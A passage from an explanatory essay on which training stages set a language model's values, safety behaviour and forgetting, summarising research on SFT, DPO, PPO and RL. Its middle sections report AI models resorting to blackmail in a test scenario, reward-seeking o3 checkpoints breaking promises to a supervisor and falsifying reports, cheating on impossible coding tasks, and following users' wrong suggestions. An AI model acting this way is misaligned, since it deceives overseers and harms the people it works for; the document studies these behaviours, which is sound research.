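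Lu and colleagues also trained two copies of a model on the same safety text and the same web text, but in opposite orders. The protection appeared only when the safety text came last, so the amount of text can't be the full explanation. The amount still mattered, because the effect almost vanished when the final portion was only a few hundredths of a percent of the size of the earlier training.

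Order can matter within a single channel too, since later updates may overwrite earlier ones. But overwriting alone doesn't explain why copies that behaved alike after SFT should react so differently to the next stage. In the belief bias result, OLMo and T5 were likewise nearly alike before fine-tuning and diverged during it. In both cases, pretraining affected how the model would respond to later training in a way that its behaviour before that training did not reveal.

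This is still not good evidence that pretraining is like genetic inheritance. Suppose the Swedish children had moved to their adoptive families at the age of ten. They would have brought both their birth parents' genes and ten years of their culture, and the equation would have included all of it in the birth parents' effect. A model is in a similar position because it has been trained on trillions of tokens of human text before fine-tuning.

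## Which training stage sets a model's values and safety behaviour

Swapping fine-tuning data between pretrained models shows how pretraining and later training combine, but it doesn't separate the later stages, which are usually SFT followed by preference optimization or RL. Two teams that separated these stages attribute most of a model's final values to SFT, while other researchers have found that RL changes how honest a model is and whose wishes it follows. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a model can learn values from preference optimization or RL only if the comparisons or rewards distinguish those values.

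### Opinions before and after preference optimization

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, measured the opinions of Llama 3 and Qwen3 models repeatedly during training instead of only at the end. They used 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. At each checkpoint, the model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgements and agreed with 92%. They call the average of these probabilities over a topic the model's value on that topic, so a rise of 0.10 in "neutral" means roughly ten more neutral answers in every hundred.

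Each SFT run used either WildChat, a set of real conversations between users and GPT-3.5, or Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers generated by an older OpenAI model. On immigration, WildChat raised the neutral share of Llama-3-3B's answers by 0.38, with most of the change in the first 9% of training. Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 0.01 but raised the supportive share by 0.15. The datasets lean the same way as the models trained on them. Among the items related to the test questions, 72.3% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive, although both datasets are mainly meant to teach models to follow instructions.

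Bhatia and colleagues then applied preference optimization with three methods: DPO, PPO (a standard RL algorithm that uses a reward model) and SimPO (a simpler variant of DPO that doesn't compare the model with its starting point). They report "minimal to no value drift" on two popular preference datasets.

This claim is too strong for the paper's own figures. PPO raised support by 0.20 on climate change and 0.11 on immigration, while SimPO raised it by 0.27 and 0.18. The largest changes from SFT were bigger, but 0.27 is hardly minimal compared with SFT's headline result of 0.38.

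They attribute the smaller changes to the better and worse responses in such datasets usually taking nearly the same stance and differing mainly in length, tone or style. To test this, they had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write one supporting and one opposing response to each of 9,453 prompts. They marked the supporting responses as better in some runs and the opposing responses in others. The table shows the resulting change in the share of Llama-3-3B's answers on immigration that took the preferred stance.

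| SFT data | Preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| WildChat | Oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Alpaca | Support | +0.07 | +0.28 | +0.06 |
| Alpaca | Oppose | +0.37 | +0.26 | −0.02 |

DPO had raised support for immigration by 0.02 with ordinary preference data, but with the contrasting pairs it raised support by 0.53 in the WildChat-trained model. On abortion, it could move the same model 0.84 towards support or 0.90 towards opposition. DPO could therefore easily overturn what the model had learned in SFT when the preference data contained contrasting pairs.

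### What the KL penalty explains

PPO barely moved the WildChat-trained model even with contrasting pairs. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty, whose strength is β. If training continues until the penalised reward is as high as possible, the result is

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

Suppose a model opposes immigration in 5% of its answers after SFT, and the reward model scores opposing answers one point higher than the rest. With a strong penalty (β = 1), the model keeps most of what SFT taught it, and the share of opposing answers rises to about 12%. As the penalty weakens, the reward has more influence on the answers, and the share rises to 74% with β = 0.25 and to practically 100% with β = 0.05.

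Bhatia and colleagues varied β and found, as expected, that larger values produced smaller shifts. But at the 0.05 used in their main experiments, the penalty alone would not limit a model's shift for long, unless the reward model scored the two stances almost equally. The penalty also can't easily explain why DPO shifted the model so much more than PPO, because DPO's loss is derived from the same penalised objective and they gave it a larger β of 0.1. SimPO has no such penalty and still shifted the model less than DPO.

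Two other differences probably contributed. The learning rate for DPO was 20 times that for PPO and SimPO, so each step could change the weights much more. PPO learns only from responses the model writes itself, whereas DPO trained on responses Qwen had written. If the WildChat-trained model almost never opposed immigration, PPO had hardly any opposing answers to reward.

The Alpaca-trained model fits this second explanation. It seems to have opposed immigration more often to begin with, since DPO towards supporting immigration cut its opposing answers by 0.13, compared with 0.02 for the WildChat-trained model. PPO raised the Alpaca-trained model's opposition to immigration by 0.37, more than DPO did, and its opposition on economic and social policy by 0.54. The paper prints exactly the same shifts for an Alpaca-trained Qwen model, probably by mistake, so this evidence comes from one model.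 PPO can evidently change a model's opinions, and how far it does so depends partly on the earlier SFT.

The penalty also complicates the claim that all stages write to one store. To compute it, developers keep a frozen copy of the SFT model and compare the current model with it throughout RL. This copy is a second store, left by the SFT stage, and it keeps influencing what the model learns. It is a little like a genome that stays active during a lifetime of learning, except that developers can turn off its influence by setting β to zero and no longer need the copy once training ends.

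### Gemini without its later training

A much larger comparison also favours SFT. In *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, an informal 2026 research update from Google DeepMind, Josh Engels and colleagues ran only SFT on the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, using Gemini's own data mixture. They compared the resulting models with the production models, which had also been through the other stages, including RL.

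The SFT-only models scored much like the production models across several kinds of test. Some tests posed dilemmas in which a model could make a misaligned choice, and others measured how often it answered harmful requests or refused harmless ones that looked harmful. In a programming task, the model had to speed up an algorithm and could cheat instead of improving the code. The team also used automated raters to look for unwanted behaviour in the models' responses to 50,000 anonymised user prompts.

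The result surprised the team. Google DeepMind does not extend the claim to other model families and notes that future versions of Gemini may differ. The post also credits pretraining and SFT together. The comparison has no results for the pretrained models alone, so it can't show how much SFT added.

One reader suggested another explanation, that Google's RL for safety doesn't work very well. If so, the result is evidence about one company's RL but only weak evidence about RL in general. Most of the rewards may also have been for coding, mathematics and other skills, with safe and unsafe responses receiving about the same reward. Similar scores before and after RL show that this RL did not change the measured behaviour much, but they don't show that RL could not change it.

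Another reader asked whether "SFT" included imitation of other models' outputs. This matters because a model trained on examples written by an RL-trained model can pick up the effects of RL without going through RL itself. WildChat may be a case of this, because it contains responses from GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with RL from human feedback. When Bhatia and colleagues looked at 500 of WildChat's neutral items, 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. Some of the neutrality that they attribute to SFT may therefore come from an earlier model's RL.

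### What a student model picks up from its teacher

In a follow-up from June 2026, Google DeepMind traced some of Gemini's odd habits to the model that wrote its SFT responses, the "teacher". The researchers had noticed that removing bad examples from SFT data often failed to remove the bad behaviour, and they wanted to know why. They studied three traits that SFT-only Gemini had:

- It expressed distress when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong.
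- It doubted that the year was really 2026 when summarising documents from that year.
- It resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario.

The researchers took 10,000 prompts from the SFT data for Olmo 3, an open model without these habits. Olmo had trained on responses to these prompts written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote a new set. The researchers then trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on each set in turn, including the original. Date confusion and blackmail persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the responses but not when the other models had. The prompts were the same every time, so the difference must have come from the responses.

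Students doubted the date less than their teachers did but blackmailed more, so the transfer was not simple copying. Distress fell when the prompts changed, while the choice of teacher made little difference to it. Distress also seemed to depend on pretraining, because Olmo showed significantly less of it than Gemini after training on the same data. So no single stage was responsible for even these three habits of one model.

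Filtering out the responses linked to a behaviour did little to reduce it. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, the Gemini or the Olmo response mentioned a date. Training the student on Gemini's responses to those prompts and Olmo's responses to the rest produced date confusion, and swapping the two sources removed it. But when the researchers dropped the 734 prompts and trained on Gemini's other responses, the student still showed almost as much date confusion as it had without filtering. The same thing happened with blackmail and 540 prompts that involved role-play.

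When an example is deleted, the student apparently fills the gap with whatever fits the rest of what the teacher taught. The women in Fiji who had heard nothing decisive about freshwater eels did something similar when they extended the taboo on morays to them. Replacing the example works better because it gives the student a different answer to learn. The researchers don't know which features of the remaining data cause the habit to return, but they could rule out *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from unrelated data written by a model with the same initial weights. Here the teacher and the student had different initial weights.

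Google DeepMind concludes that once a teacher model has learned a behaviour, for instance through RL, it is easier to pass on to other models. RL could therefore shape Gemini even when it appears to have no effect. The experiments do not show that this happened, because nobody traced the date confusion or the blackmail to a teacher's RL, and the teacher may have learned both from its own SFT. Still, "SFT only" describes the last kind of training a model received, and a teacher's RL may have shaped the data used for it.

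### Siding with the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that RL changes a model's dispositions. It compares checkpoints from a single RL run for OpenAI's o3 that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. The later checkpoints had only had more of this RL, so differences between checkpoints can't be due to different pretraining or SFT.

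The researchers were looking for *reward-seeking*, a model's tendency to do whatever it believes the grader will reward. This is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows the developer's intentions. To tell the two apart, the researchers trained two copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. For one copy, the documents described company leaders who insisted on honesty and a grader that rewarded finishing the task. For the other, they described the reverse.

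Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool. It could keep the promise and fail, or break the promise and finish the work. This is how often each one broke it:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The same beliefs made a difference of 16 percentage points early in RL and 78 points late. A second test, which gave the model a reason to falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. A reader who saw only the right-hand column might conclude that more RL had made the model more honest.

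The researchers used harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, to test whether later checkpoints were just better at absorbing the invented documents. They set the grader against users, the company's leaders and a fictional European law, and also set these three against one another. Across 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader rose during RL, while preferences among the other three changed comparatively little. This is hard to explain if the later checkpoints were only learning the documents better. The rise was pronounced on two of the four main tests and weaker, with mixed evidence, on the other two.

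Like the swaps of fine-tuning data, this experiment crosses two influences. The documents supplied beliefs through next-token prediction, and RL affected how strongly the model acted on beliefs about the grader. Zenaida doves seem to do something comparable when they learn from experience which birds to watch. The biggest change from RL was in whom the model chose to follow, which a test of ordinary behaviour can easily miss.

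Two models can score the same on safety tests and still differ in what they would do if they came to believe the grader wanted something else. The tests might miss such a difference in Gemini too. Google DeepMind's comparison doesn't rule it out, and o3's RL run had no safety training, so we can't infer from it whether Gemini has this problem.

### How a trait spreads when nobody rewards it

Nobody at OpenAI needs to have rewarded o3 for thinking about graders. A trait can spread in RL because it tends to occur in responses that succeed for other reasons. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the *Price equation*, which evolutionary biologists use to calculate how the average level of a trait changes under selection. For a trait that one can recognise from the response itself, it reduces to

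change in the trait's average level = covariance of ω and the trait

where ω is a response's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The covariance is positive if responses with the trait gain probability on average and negative if they lose it. Suppose half of a model's answers agree with the user. If a step multiplies the probability of those answers by 1.1 and of the others by 0.9, the covariance is 0.05, and the share that agrees rises from 50% to 55%.

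Nothing in the derivation is specific to RL, so the equation also works for SFT and can't show that the two stages differ. It is a form of bookkeeping, useful for drawing attention to what the training signal happens to correlate with.

Soubki and colleagues tested this with a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each training prompt included a user's suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct, and the researchers varied how often the suggestion was right.

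For example, a model that can't do the arithmetic and has four options either accepts the suggestion or guesses among the other three.

| Suggestion is right | Accepting it succeeds | Guessing another option succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 10% | 30% |
| 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% | 17% |
| 90% | 90% | 3% |

When suggestions are right 25% of the time, accepting them has no advantage. Above that, accepting them earns more reward, so RL will encourage it even though the reward isn't defined in terms of suggestions. After training with suggestions that were right at least half the time, the models followed almost every *wrong* suggestion in the test. The conditions used the same algorithm and reward rule but differed in how well agreement with the user predicted success.

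The same reasoning applies to reward-seeking, but with many tasks instead of one. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) sets out a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

*Physics of RL* suggests that variety in the training tasks may be one such pressure towards reward-seeking. Training reinforces a trick for one kind of puzzle only when that puzzle comes up, whereas working out what the grader rewards may help a little with every task. In the post's toy model, where habits carry over between tasks, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still come to dominate if there are enough different environments. For this to happen, thinking about reward must help on average and carry over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do.

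### Rewarding good behaviour

If RL spreads any trait that correlates with reward, it should be able to spread good traits too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They replaced 5% of a model's usual RL data with invented conversations about health, law, education and other subjects, and rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction. They trained a comparison model on the usual data alone, using the same amount of computation.

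The model with the extra training did better on 44 of 53 separate tests of safety and beneficial behaviour, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. The change was a statistically significant improvement on 30 tests and a significant decline on three. Training on health conversations alone also improved behaviour in other areas. In a test with impossible programming tasks, the score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

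The most useful result for comparing explanations comes from a control in which Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions instead of the beneficial traits. On ten representative tests, the control produced no significant improvement over the comparison model, whereas rewarding the traits had significantly improved scores on seven. Both runs used the same training stage, prompts and amount of data, so the difference must have come from what the reward favoured.

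Part of the gain came with more refusals, which rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the safety tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat. But on the questions that both models answered, the specially trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests, so refusals can't account for most of the improvement.

The new behaviour also seemed harder to remove. After further training on bad medical advice, the specially trained model's score on a general misalignment test fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model from before RL. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because any large amount of RL might have made the model more resistant. A fairer comparison would have used the model with ordinary RL.

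### Stage or contrast

The contrast in the training signal explains these results better than the training stage does. DPO went from a weak influence on opinions to a strong one when the preference pairs changed, and RL did the same for beneficial behaviour when the reward changed. In SFT, the contrast is between the example responses and what the model would otherwise have written. WildChat's examples were far more neutral about immigration than the pretrained Llama was, so SFT had a lot to change.

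SFT also has the advantage of coming first. It works on a model that has barely begun to act like an assistant, whereas RL usually starts from one that already does. Neither Bhatia and colleagues nor Google DeepMind reversed the order, so they can't separate the effect of imitation from the effect of going first. In the o3 experiment, next-token training came last, and it cut the late checkpoint's promise-breaking to 9% when the documents described a grader that rewarded honesty. This suggests that imitating text can also change behaviour a great deal after RL.

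Contrast is also only part of the explanation. Training on the same pairs with PPO, DPO and SimPO produced very different shifts, though the learning rates also differed, so it is hard to say how much of this is due to the methods themselves. PPO also had a much larger effect on models previously trained on Alpaca than on those trained on WildChat. How far a training signal moves a model depends on what the model already does, particularly when training rewards responses that the model itself writes.

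This partly supports the view that the stages are one channel fed with different data. SFT and DPO both changed opinions when their data favoured the change, and PPO did so in at least one model. But the stages differ in where the contrast between better and worse responses comes from. In SFT, somebody has to supply the better response, while in RL the model produces both the successes and the failures. RL can therefore strengthen a habit that appears in nobody's examples, as long as the model shows it occasionally and is rewarded for it. Reward-seeking in o3 probably grew this way, though pretraining may still have supplied the idea, since people have written a great deal online about how developers grade their models.

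## Same optimizer, different changes: forgetting and weight updates

Training a model on something new can damage its existing abilities, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. We should expect some damage if every stage changes the same weights, as premise 3 holds. But SFT seems to do more damage than RL. In 2025, two research groups found that RL usually left a language model's old abilities almost intact while SFT often harmed them badly, even though both groups trained their language models with AdamW for both methods.

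### Forgetting after SFT and after RL

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use. SFT and RL used the same prompts. For mathematics and chemistry, SFT trained the model to imitate correct solutions written by stronger models. RL used GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. The researchers also taught a robot-control model to pick up a can, then checked whether it could still open and close drawers.

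For the language models, they measured forgetting as the fall in scores on six unrelated benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, programming and following instructions. A method can avoid forgetting by learning nothing, so they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between learning and forgetting. With RL, scores on the new task rose while scores on the benchmarks barely changed. SFT could reach similar scores on the new task only by losing old abilities, and the loss was steepest when the new task was mathematics. Larger models, with 7 and 14 billion weights, showed the same trade-off when trained on chemistry with SFT.

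*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared a month after *RL's Razor*, reports much the same for Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion weights. The SFT data came from a larger Llama model. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B in percentage points. A negative drop is a slight improvement.

| New task | SFT: gain | SFT: drop elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: drop elsewhere |
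|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Models released by other developers fit this pattern too. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found a negligible loss of instruction-following ability in several small DeepSeek models that had gone through further RL.

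### Distance from the starting model

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a measure that would predict forgetting under any training method. The best predictor they found was KL(starting model‖trained model), averaged over prompts from the *new* task, so a developer can calculate it without testing every old ability.

Much of the evidence comes from a network small enough to train many times. It learned to recognise items of clothing and to label pictures of handwritten digits as odd or even. It gave the label by naming a digit, and any even digit was correct for an even picture and any odd digit for an odd one, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct for a picture of a 6. The network was then trained further on the digits alone and tested on how much it had forgotten about clothing. In one SFT version, the label was 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one, whereas RL rewarded any correct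 answer.

In the small network, the results for SFT and RL fell on a single curve when forgetting was plotted against KL divergence, and that curve accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. In the language models, a curve of the same type accounted for 71%. The distance the weights had moved was a much poorer predictor, accounting for 34% to 58% of the variation in the small network, depending on how the researchers measured it.

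In the example with answers A, B and C, the model starts with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and both B and C are correct. It shows how the two methods can end up at different distances from the starting model. The table gives KL(trained model‖starting model) in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Shenfeld and colleagues' predictor uses the opposite direction, but their theory uses this one, which stays finite when a model stops giving wrong answers altogether.

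| What the trained model answers | Distance from the start |
|---|---|
| Always C | 2.30 |
| Always B | 1.61 |
| B two-thirds of the time, C one-third | 1.20 |

A model that starts out right 30% of the time must move at least log(1/0.3), or 1.20 nats, to be always right. Any further distance depends on which right answers it gives. Always answering C, as SFT on the demonstrator's answers teaches, adds 1.10 nats, while settling on B adds 0.41. Measuring the distance in the other direction gives the same order. If the trained model still gives each unwanted answer 1% of the time, the distance is 3.34 nats for C, 2.89 for B and 2.62 for a model that keeps the original ratio of B to C.

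Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient RL converges on the always-correct distribution closest to the model's starting point, which here is the mixture of B and C. One condition is that in each round the model fits its own successful answers almost exactly. Ordinary policy gradients take small steps and end at B alone, but the natural gradient reaches the mixture. The update rule therefore has some effect on how far RL moves a model, but under either rule the model ends up closer to its starting point than if it had learned to answer C.

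### SFT on answers close to the model's own

If distance from the starting model determines forgetting, SFT should cause little forgetting when the labels are close to what the model would have answered. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this in the small network. For each picture, they took the network's initial probabilities, removed the wrong digits and rescaled the rest to sum to 1. (If A is removed, probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for A, B and C become two-thirds B and one-third C.) SFT on labels drawn from these probabilities caused less forgetting than RL did.

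This result is the most useful for judging the objection because the researchers kept the SFT loss and changed only the labels. It also shows that RL is not inherently better than SFT at preserving old knowledge. In another test, SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model matched RL's trade-off between learning and forgetting.

They also checked whether RL forgets less because it learns from failures as well as successes, but found that forgetting depended on whether the model had written the answers itself. On the chemistry task, a simplified form of RL that used only the model's correct answers did about as well as GRPO. A model trained with SimPO on correct and incorrect answers from other models forgot about as much as one trained with SFT.

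Chen and colleagues came to the same conclusion by removing parts of RL one at a time. Without the KL penalty, GRPO had a similar trade-off in every case except Llama models learning to follow instructions. Without GRPO's advantage calculation, Llama 3.1 8B gained only 7.5 points on the arithmetic puzzles instead of 60.4, but still forgot nothing. They then tried Iterative-SFT, which trains the model on its own correct answers and generates a new set at the start of each pass through the prompts. It was at least about as accurate as ordinary SFT, with little or no forgetting.

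To explain this, they represent a model's behaviour as two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. In their simulation, SFT covers the target partly by taking probability from the old curve, whereas RL moves the new curve towards the target and leaves the old one unchanged. This result depends on the setup. SFT forgets slightly less than RL if the model has only one curve, and RL also begins to forget if the target is far enough away. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a similar mixture mathematically. When SFT uses only new examples, the share of old behaviour at the optimum is zero. If 10% of the examples are old, the share is 10%. RL keeps the old behaviour in this analysis, but only because its target explicitly includes that behaviour, which is a strong assumption.

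One of Chen and colleagues' results does not fit the KL explanation well. In *Self-SFT*, a model imitates correct answers that it wrote before training. These answers come from the same kind of distribution that worked best in the small network, so they should cause very little forgetting. Yet when Llama 3.2 1B learned the general-knowledge task this way, its scores on other tasks fell by 34.6 points. They fell by 28.9 points when it imitated the larger model's answers and by 0.3 with GRPO.

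This is probably because a few sampled answers are a poor substitute for a whole distribution. Chen and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt and trained the model twice on the correct ones, and a model can learn those particular answers instead of the probabilities behind them. Self-SFT did move the model a long way, with a measured KL of about 39, compared with 48 for ordinary SFT and 4 for GRPO. But it caused more forgetting than ordinary SFT despite the lower KL. Across all their models, methods and tasks, the correlation between KL and forgetting was only 0.52.

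*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) also found mixed results. The correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was moderately positive on one dataset and often negative on another, and each correlation was based on only six models. KL divergence therefore seems to be a useful warning sign, but Shenfeld and colleagues' term "law" is too strong.

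### The learning rate

Two papers from late 2026 suggest that the contrast between SFT and RL depends a lot on how researchers chose their settings. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, point out that people normally choose the SFT settings that give the highest score on the new task. In one of their comparisons, a lower learning rate and smaller batches lowered the tool-use score by about 1 percentage point but reduced the loss of older abilities by more than 9 points. They also reran the general-knowledge task with Llama 3.1 8B, where Chen and colleagues had seen the worst forgetting. With gentler settings, SFT matched GRPO's score on the new task and lost essentially nothing elsewhere.

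Chen and colleagues also tried a lower learning rate for Self-SFT, but the model then learned the task less well, even with more passes through the data. Joshi and colleagues' smaller batches may account for some of the disagreement, because they allow more updates per pass. The result in *RL's Razor* is harder to attribute to learning rate, because the paper compared the best trade-offs over a wide range of settings, and the learning rates for SFT and RL largely overlapped. Rates lower than those it tried might still have helped SFT.

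On-policy training does appear to be less sensitive to the choice of training settings. Joshi and colleagues compared SFT with a method in which a copy of the model sees the demonstration and scores text that the model writes without seeing it. This method preserved old abilities over a wider range of settings than SFT did. But when the researchers tuned it only for the new task, it too could lose much of those abilities for a small extra gain on that task.

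*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) reports a cleaner test of which model should write the training text. A small Llama model learned from the probabilities that a larger teacher model gave to each token. The teacher wrote the text in some runs and the student did in others, with everything else unchanged. At the lower of two learning rates, the average score on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At the higher rate, five times as large, it fell by 11 to 14 points. At both rates, forgetting was about the same whichever model wrote the text, though students that wrote their own did better on harder versions of an arithmetic puzzle.

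This is strong evidence about distillation, but it applies less directly to RL. A teacher's probabilities carry far more information than a checker's pass-or-fail mark, whoever wrote the text, and RL may damage old abilities less partly for that reason. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) argues that SFT does harm when it combines hard training with text unlike what the model would write, and that the next-token loss alone isn't enough to cause the harm.

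### How many weights change

RL also seems to change far fewer weights than SFT does. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after each stage, counting a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. RL, which in this paper includes DPO and similar methods, left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, while SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged. Nearly every weight matrix had a similar share of the changes.

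They then tested whether training only the weights that RL had changed would be enough. After an ordinary run, they noted which weights had changed, returned to the starting model and repeated the training with the same data and settings, but with the gradient set to zero for all the other weights. With PRIME, an RL method that also rewards intermediate steps, the ordinary model scored 69.8% on a mathematics test and the restricted one scored 72.2%. About 90% of the weights were the same in both models. Most of this overlap was guaranteed, because the frozen weights were the ones that hadn't changed in the first run. The test scores are better evidence that training only the other weights was enough.

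Much of the apparent separation between the part of the network that RL changes and the rest comes from rounding. If RL did change only its own small part, the stages would store what they learn in partly separate places, and premise 3 would be in doubt.

Language models usually run in *bfloat16*, a 16-bit number format precise to only two or three decimal digits. A weight of 0.02 has to move by about 0.00008 before its bfloat16 value changes. At a typical RL learning rate of 0.000003, an optimizer such as AdamW moves a weight by roughly 0.000003 per step. Even if every step moved the weight in the same direction, its bfloat16 value would take about 26 steps to change.

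Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of weights receive a gradient at each step of RL, but about 99% of the bfloat16 values stay the same. Training software typically keeps a second copy of the weights in a more precise 32-bit format, where changes too small to alter the bfloat16 values can add up. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, counted the changes in both copies while training a Qwen model with 30 billion weights. On average, a step of GRPO changed 99.5% of the 32-bit weights but only 0.6% of the bfloat16 ones. In a coarser 8-bit format, the share was 0.07%.

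These figures describe single steps, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues compared models before and after whole training runs. Rounding matters there too. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training entirely in 32-bit numbers, the models performed just as well and no weights were left unchanged. Rounding also makes the result of the restricted training run less surprising, since freezing weights that had moved too little to register has little effect.

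SFT generally uses bfloat16 as well, so rounding alone can't explain why it changes so many more weights. The learning rate again explains much of the difference. In Piskorz and colleagues' experiment, 85% to 90% of weights stayed practically unchanged at the lower rate and 52% to 60% at the higher one. Letting the student write the text did not increase that share. They warn that comparisons of published models mix up the effect of the data's source with the effects of the learning rate and other settings.

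The kind of data may still affect how many weights change. Mukherjee and colleagues found that SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar responses left about 7% unchanged. The models and training recipes also differed, so we don't know how much of the gap is due to the data. Even so, these results suggest that we can't reliably tell whether a model has been through SFT or RL from the number of weights that changed.

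### Which weights change

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that rounding hides a more interesting difference from SFT, which is that RL's visible changes tend to fall on the same weights. Using a stricter test for changes in bfloat16, they found that RL left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for SFT. They reason that because the 32-bit copy accumulates small changes, a weight that RL kept pushing in one direction would eventually change in bfloat16 too. Five RL runs from the same starting model also changed many of the same weights, despite using different data and algorithms. In the layer they report, the overlap between two runs was about 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with roughly 0.43 expected by chance.

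Their main claim is about the *principal directions* of the weight matrices. A weight matrix turns one list of numbers into another, and it can be written as a sum of simple patterns. Each pattern maps one input direction to one output direction with a certain strength. The principal directions are those of the strongest patterns. When Zhu and colleagues compared the matrices before and after training, they found that RL had hardly rotated these directions and had left the patterns' strengths almost the same, while SFT had changed both considerably more.

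They also examined individual weights by rebuilding each matrix from only its strongest patterns and marking the largest entries in the result. RL had changed fewer of these "principal weights" than expected by chance, and more of the weights that were small to begin with.

Both measurements are somewhat weaker evidence than they seem. A large weight has to move further than a small one before the change shows up in bfloat16, and principal weights are often large. Counting visible changes would therefore make RL seem to avoid principal weights even if it moved every weight by the same amount. The small rotation could also result from small updates. Zhu and colleagues' theorem limits the rotation in proportion to the size of the update, and it would apply to a small SFT update as well.

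They also scrambled two layers of a model in a way that left its outputs the same. In those layers, the overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance. They take this as proof that the structure of the pretrained weights guides RL. But after scrambling, a given position no longer holds the same weight, so much of the overlap would disappear anyway.

Their training experiments are more convincing. When they let RL change only the principal half of the weights, the model learned worst. When they let it change only the small and non-principal weights, about 70% of the total, the model closely tracked an ordinary run. Rounding may have made the principal weights harder to train here too. But they also tested PiSSA, a version of LoRA that targets the principal directions. In RL it did no better than ordinary LoRA, and at higher learning rates it often collapsed. So RL probably works better away from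 the principal directions, although the size of its updates may explain much of the difference from SFT.

It's less clear that this protects old abilities. In the small network, measures of weight change predicted forgetting much less well than KL divergence did. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) looked at *circuits*, groups of components that carry out a task together. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, SFT damaged more of the existing circuits than RL did, but RL was again slower to learn the new task.

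### On-policy data and the question of channels

Low forgetting isn't good evidence that RL is a separate channel, because SFT can achieve it too. Researchers got SFT to forget about as little as RL by choosing labels close to the model's own answers, by copying an RL-trained model, by collecting new answers for each pass and by lowering the learning rate. None required a different optimizer. Weight changes don't show that RL is a separate channel either, since they depend heavily on the learning rate and the number format. On these points, the objection is largely right that one update rule can produce both patterns.

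But "different data" is an incomplete description, because on-policy data keep changing with the model. Self-SFT and Iterative-SFT both use the model's own correct answers. The main difference is that Iterative-SFT keeps collecting new ones as the model changes, which was enough to remove most of the forgetting in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

SFT on an RL-trained model's outputs does nearly as well as RL without any new attempts, but only because RL has already found answers worth copying. Like individual learning, RL has to find what works before anyone can copy it, and that would be true even if RL caused as much forgetting as SFT.

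## Replacing the optimizer while keeping the reward

If sharing an update rule makes the training stages a single channel, changing the rule should have a large effect. In 2026, several groups trained language models with different optimizers on the same data or for the same reward. Two of the groups also used evolution strategies (ES), which don't need gradients from backpropagation.

### SGD, AdamW and Muon

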